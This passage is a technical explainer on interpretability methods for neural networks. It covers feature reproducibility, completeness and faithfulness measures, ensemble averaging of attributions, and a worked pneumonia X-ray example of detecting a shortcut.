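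Another approach restricts which directions an autoencoder can learn. *Archetypal* autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced for vision models in 2025, tie each feature to typical examples derived from the training data, which leaves less room for arbitrary rotations. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions with this method on text. They also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little, since unstable features contribute little to the standard reconstruction error. That could reduce instability, but it made reconstruction substantially worse.

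Pooling features across runs avoided this drawback. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most reproducible features and trained it briefly, on about two million tokens. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK autoencoder. On standard tests of usefulness, it did slightly better on two measures, including the accuracy of feature descriptions, and slightly worse on two others. A dictionary built from the least reproducible features did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights.

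The brief training also made some of the selected features less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions can help with reconstruction. A dictionary made only of highly reproducible features may therefore miss part of what the network represents. Pooling requires several training runs, although a modest number was enough to remove most unstable features.

Pooling features resembles DASH, but it has an advantage for a hospital that wants to understand its installed network. DASH averages attributions over different models, whereas the pooled features all come from one network's activations and so can still help to explain that network. If the hospital replaced the network with a retrained one, it would have to learn the features again.

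## Choosing the level of explanation

An explanation needs the right amount of detail, so the level with the highest run-to-run agreement is not always the best one. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, borrows an example from the psychologist Frank Keil, in which someone asks why John boarded the train from New Haven to New York. A good answer is that he had tickets for a Broadway show. It is also true that he stepped aboard with his right foot and then his left, and that he believed the train went to New York, but the first answer is too detailed and the second too general.

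If John made the trip again, he might board with the other foot or be going to visit a friend, but he would still believe that the train went to New York. The most general answer is also the most stable because it is true of almost every passenger on every trip, so we learn little about John from it.

Explanations at too low a level can hide differences between models. Ross trained networks on images of a white square whose size always varied with the brightness of the background. An ordinary network used both cues and scored about 75% on two test sets, in each of which only one cue predicted the label. Ross then trained two networks together, penalizing them for having similar explanations in terms of size and brightness. One learned to use size and the other brightness. Each was nearly perfect on the test set where its cue predicted the label and no better than chance on the other. Ross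 thinks it would have been very hard to obtain these two networks with penalties on pixel gradients alone.

### What a higher level leaves out

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss a trade-off between abstraction and faithfulness. A complete description of a network would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could understand it. Simplifying it makes it easier to understand but discards some of what the network computes. They think researchers debugging a model or looking for signs of an illness need more detail, while a user deciding whether to trust one prediction generally needs less.

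Explaining a model's score for a chest film with named findings instead of pixels loses the location of the evidence. For example, "consolidation raised the score" could refer to either lung. The explanation also omits any influence that is not on the list of findings, and it depends on the films used as labelled examples.

Methods that discover concepts automatically need no labels, but they may need another trained component. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues cut images into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines objects, and group the segments by the activations each produces in the network under study. Anything the segmentation network fails to outline, perhaps a faint shadow on an X-ray film, may never become a concept.

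### Completeness

*Completeness* is the share of a model's behaviour that a set of units accounts for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure it by how well the concept scores alone predict the correct class:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_model − A_guess).

A_model is the network's accuracy, and A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing. A_concepts is the accuracy when a small network, trained for this purpose, turns the concept scores back into activations and the rest of the original network makes predictions from them. If accuracy on the films is 90% for the original network, 50% for random guessing and 74% using only the five findings, completeness is (74 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.6.

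Completeness differs from the share of relevant concepts that the list contains. In an example from Yeh, Kim and colleagues, the prediction depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present, and each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess, so completeness is 0.

Low completeness is easier to interpret than high completeness. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that if the concept scores are not enough to recover the predictions, the model is probably using other information, and the most important concept may be missing. High completeness shows only that the concepts contain enough information to recover the predictions, and the model may not use them. In the example with two equal inputs, x₁ alone reproduces every prediction of the model with weights (0, 2), although that model does not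 use x₁.

A set of concepts could also predict the correct labels without matching the network's own mistakes. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, therefore compare against the model's outputs instead of the labels. They consider an autoencoder that turns a network's activations into concepts and back. If the rest of the network changes its output by at most L times any change in the activations, then

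MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE.

RE is the error in the reconstructed activations, FE is the resulting error in the output, and MCE is the smallest output error that any function of the concepts could achieve. A good reconstruction guarantees that the concepts are nearly complete, but the predictions may be preserved even when the reconstruction is poor. On a ResNet-50, FE was only about a quarter of its upper limit just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier, mainly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output.

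Attributions to such concepts describe the network running on reconstructed activations. Even if they sum exactly to that network's output, their sum differs from the original network's output by FE.

### Testing explanations with random concepts

A concept explanation usually gives the user a few concepts for each class, each with an importance score. To check its faithfulness, researchers use a *surrogate*, a formula or small network meant to reproduce the model's output from the explanation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) argues that earlier surrogates were too complex. A complex surrogate can make up for a poor explanation in ways the user never sees.

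Their own measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's value by its importance and adds up the products. It compares the results with the model's outputs for every class, not just the predicted one. One version of the error is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations of known quality for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of about 100 kinds of object. The perfect explanation copies the network's final layer, with the direction of each class's weight vector as a concept and the vector's length as that concept's importance. The second keeps these concepts but has importance scores drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1. The third has random importance scores of the same kind and random concepts drawn from a normal distribution.

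The table shows how often each surrogate predicted the same class as the network, along with SURF's probability error. ICE and ConceptSHAP are earlier methods for discovering concepts, each with its own faithfulness measure. ConceptSHAP's measure is the completeness score of Yeh, Kim and colleagues.

| Explanation | ICE measure | ConceptSHAP measure | SURF | SURF probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
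| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importance | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importance | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The ICE measure ignores importance scores, so it could not show that they were random. The ConceptSHAP measure gave random concepts much higher scores than perfect ones. Its surrogate, which has about a million trainable parameters, could in principle have reproduced the final layer from the perfect concepts, so training probably failed in that case. With random concepts, the surrogate did learn to recover the predicted class. A high completeness score is therefore weak evidence for a set of concepts unless random concepts score much lower.

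Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that discover concepts, allowing each method five concepts per class.

| Method | Same class as the network | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD (Grobrügge and colleagues) | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

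They conclude that none of the seven is faithful. On a different task, estimating people's ages from photographs, the estimates of the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and both then levelled off.

SURF is strict in two ways that may not matter to a user who only wants to know which concept was most important. First, most of the methods look for concepts in images of one class at a time, so they do badly on the other classes, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. Second, SURF penalises importance scores that are in the right proportions but on the wrong scale, since halving them all changes the probabilities. The measure applies only to the final layer. The benchmark did not involve retraining the networks, so its results don't show how well explanations agree between training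 runs.

### Perfect stability without information

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation gets the best possible score for stability under input changes. It also gets the best possible score for stability under retraining. For example, a heat map that always highlights the centre of the film would be identical for every patient and every network.

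Their second measure, infidelity, exposes such an explanation. For an explanation Φ and a random change I to the input, it is

infidelity = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

the average squared difference between the drop in output that the explanation predicts and the actual drop. Take the models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), give both the input (3, 3), and set one of the two inputs to zero at random. Each model's own gradient correctly predicts a drop of 6 or 0, so its infidelity is 0, but the two gradients have nothing in common. The constant explanation (1, 1) is the same for both models. It predicts a drop of 3 every time, which is always wrong by 3, so its infidelity is 9.

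Milder smoothing can make explanations both less sensitive to small input changes and more faithful to the model. When Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues averaged explanations over slightly altered copies of the input, sensitivity and infidelity both fell in most cases. But according to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), no explanation can be as faithful, robust, smooth and simple as possible all at once unless the function being explained has a constant gradient.

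### Should explanations agree between runs?

Schuster and Boge defend robustness as a condition for trusting explanations, because a result that survives changes in factors that should not matter is less likely to be a fluke. They quote the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". They ask that a single method give consistent explanations in related cases and that different methods agree. They do not think agreement is enough, since every method could give the same wrong explanation.

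The seed, for example, should not matter to someone studying pneumonia. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) reports a similar view from the philosopher Leif Hancox-Li, that explanations are less relevant to reality if they differ across equally good models. But training runs are not independent in Levins's sense, because they share their data and architecture, so the resulting models can all learn the same shortcut.

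One argument for accepting variation is that an explanation is meant to describe a particular model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) argues that an explanation should change when the model's parameters change, and criticises methods that behave more like edge detectors. *ExSum* (2022) argues that robustness generally conflicts with correctness, because a model that reasons differently about two inputs should get two different explanations. The same argument applies to two networks that reason differently about the same input.

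Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, show how averaging can hide a legitimate disagreement. They trained five networks on artificial data in which the first two features were equally important. The average SHAP values were 3.90 for the first feature and 4.65 for the second, so the second wrongly appeared to matter more. One of the five networks, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked the first feature higher.

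One proposed method keeps only the statements on which all good models agree. In this example, they agree that the first two features matter more than the third, and the third more than the fourth, but they disagree on the order of the first two. The method currently works for linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. A user could apply the same rule to a few neural networks, but each additional network can only remove statements, so the result would depend on how many networks the user trained.

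In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), language models apply a looser rule. They split many explanations into single claims, such as that a high balance raises the risk of losing a customer who joined recently, and keep those that more than half of the explanations support. The result is more detailed, but this rule would also discard the ranking from the network that differs from the others.

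A hospital that wants to understand its installed network has more reason to favor explanations that vary across training runs, while a researcher studying pneumonia has more reason to favor explanations that agree.

### Averaging over runs instead of changing the level

A user can also keep the raw inputs and average their attributions over several networks, as Woerl and colleagues did with saliency maps and DASH does with SHAP values. Ley and colleagues tested averaging on five financial data sets, mostly about credit risk. For each data set, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting weights. They combined networks into 50 ensembles that shared no networks and compared all 1,225 pairs of ensembles.

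Ley and colleagues' strictest measure counts two explanations as equal only if they have the same top five features, in any order, with the same signs. The table shows the results for SmoothGrad. For the last column, they found paths between pairs of networks along which the loss stays low, took additional networks from these paths and slightly altered their weights at random. This enlarged each ensemble of four without training more networks independently.

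| Data set | Features | Single networks | Ensembles of four | Enlarged ensembles of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 57% | 75% | 83% |
| Adult Income | 6 | 29% | 48% | 61% |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 23 | 6% | 25% | 55% |
| German Credit | 70 | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0% | 4% | 11% |

Larger ensembles gave more stable explanations. With the input gradient on Give Me Some Credit, the median chance of keeping the same top five features rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ordinary ensembles of 20. On HELOC, raising agreement from 0% to about 40% took 12 ordinary networks, or two with the additional variants. Test accuracy did not fall.

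The single networks may have been unusually unstable. Ley and colleagues left out weight decay and dropout because these could have reduced the variation they wanted to study. The data sets are also hard to compare, since two lists of five features are much more likely to match when there are only six features in total.

As with DASH, the averaged explanation describes the ensemble, which may not be the model in use. The gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) average to (1, 1), the explanation that had an infidelity of 9 for either model. Its infidelity is 0 for a model that averages the two models' predictions. Laberge and colleagues note that for SHAP and other methods that are linear in the model, averaging the explanations gives the same result as explaining the average model. A lender can therefore make the averaged explanation faithful by using the whole ensemble to make decisions, but it must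 then run every application through all the networks.

Averaging does not make the units easier to understand, and it can dilute rare behaviour. If one network in ten relies on a marker in the corner of the film, the marker appears in the average at a tenth of its strength. Explaining at a higher level avoids training several networks for each explanation, but loses detail that averaging would keep. A user can also combine the two by scoring regions in several networks and averaging the scores.

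### A procedure for choosing

A comparison of levels can follow these steps:

1. State the purpose. Decide whether the explanation is about the installed network, the training procedure or the disease, since this determines whether disagreement between runs is a finding or an error.
2. List the candidate levels. Include at least one that does not depend on a list of concepts, so that unexpected influences can show up.
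3. Measure run-to-run agreement at each level. Use the same networks and inputs throughout, and compare each score with a baseline that has the same number of units and the same smoothing.
4. Measure faithfulness at each level. Remove or alter units in the network that the explanation is supposed to describe, and check whether its output changes as predicted. For concepts, repeat the test with random ones.
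5. Check what is left unexplained. Compute completeness, then find the inputs on which predictions from the concept scores differ most from the network's own, and examine those inputs at a lower level.
6. Choose the level that best serves the purpose, or report two levels together if one is easier to understand and the other covers more.

Steps 3 and 4 can give conflicting results. If a level is faithful but unstable, the networks probably work differently from each other. If it is stable but unfaithful, more training runs will not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong explanation.

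### Four purposes

An explanation that justifies one decision has to describe the network that made it, so faithfulness to that network matters more than agreement with other networks. Named findings suit a radiologist, and a region map can show where on the film the evidence lies. If networks that perform about equally well would give a different main reason for the same decision, the explanation should mention this, because the person affected might otherwise take the reason as a settled fact about their case.

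**Finding unexpected shortcuts.** A fixed list of concepts is a poor choice for finding unexpected shortcuts, since nobody can list a shortcut they do not expect. Learned features can reveal influences whether or not they have a specific location in the image, so it makes sense to use them alongside a pixel or region map. Variation between runs is also useful. If only some networks rely on the marker, a network can be trained on the same data without relying on it, and the hospital may be able to choose such a network.

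To learn about the phenomenon being modeled, researchers should choose units that mean something outside the network, such as anatomical regions or laboratory measurements, and group those that are too strongly correlated to separate. They can then average over many runs or keep only the statements on which all the runs agree. Neither method removes a shortcut that every run has learned, so they also need evidence from outside the model, such as images from another hospital.

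*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) discusses a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Ley and colleagues warn that periodic retraining can make inconsistent explanations worse. An ensemble reduces the change in explanations caused by the random seed. Fixed feature groups, such as one for all kinds of income, keep the advice in the same terms after each update.

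But new data can also give a lender good reasons to change its explanations. To distinguish these changes from those caused by the random seed, the lender can train several networks on the old data and several on the new. If the average explanations of the two groups of networks differ much more than they would from changing the seed alone, the change is real and applicants should hear about it.

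### An example in which the most stable level is not the best

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its pneumonia network relies on anything it should not. It trains nine more networks with different random seeds and compares three levels of explanation on the same X-rays. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Level | Run-to-run agreement | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
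| Pixels | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 60 regions | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Five named findings | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between two networks' explanations. Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores of units in the installed network and how much its pneumonia score drops when the hospital removes those units. Pixels and regions each have a completeness of 1 because either set covers the whole film.

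The findings are by far the most stable and nearly as faithful as the regions, but their low completeness suggests that something is missing. The staff look at the films where predictions from the five findings differ most from the network's. Most have a marker in the corner showing that they came from a portable machine, which hospitals tend to use for patients too ill to leave their beds.

The region maps show that three of the ten networks, including the installed one, rely on the marker. Covering it lowers their pneumonia scores by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.01 for the other seven. The list of findings has no entry for markers, so explanations at that level look much the same for all ten.

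The shortcut also accounts for much of the disagreement between the region maps. In 21 of the 45 pairs of networks, one network relies on the marker and the other does not. Average agreement is 0.38 for these pairs and 0.70 for the other 24. The overall average of 0.55 therefore partly reflects the difference that the hospital was looking for.

Regions are the best of the three levels for this purpose. The hospital can still show radiologists the named findings, which are easier to read, as long as it includes a region map. It could also switch to one of the seven networks that do not rely on the marker, or cover the markers in the training films and retrain. After either change, it should measure completeness again, because the five findings may account for more of the new network's behavior.
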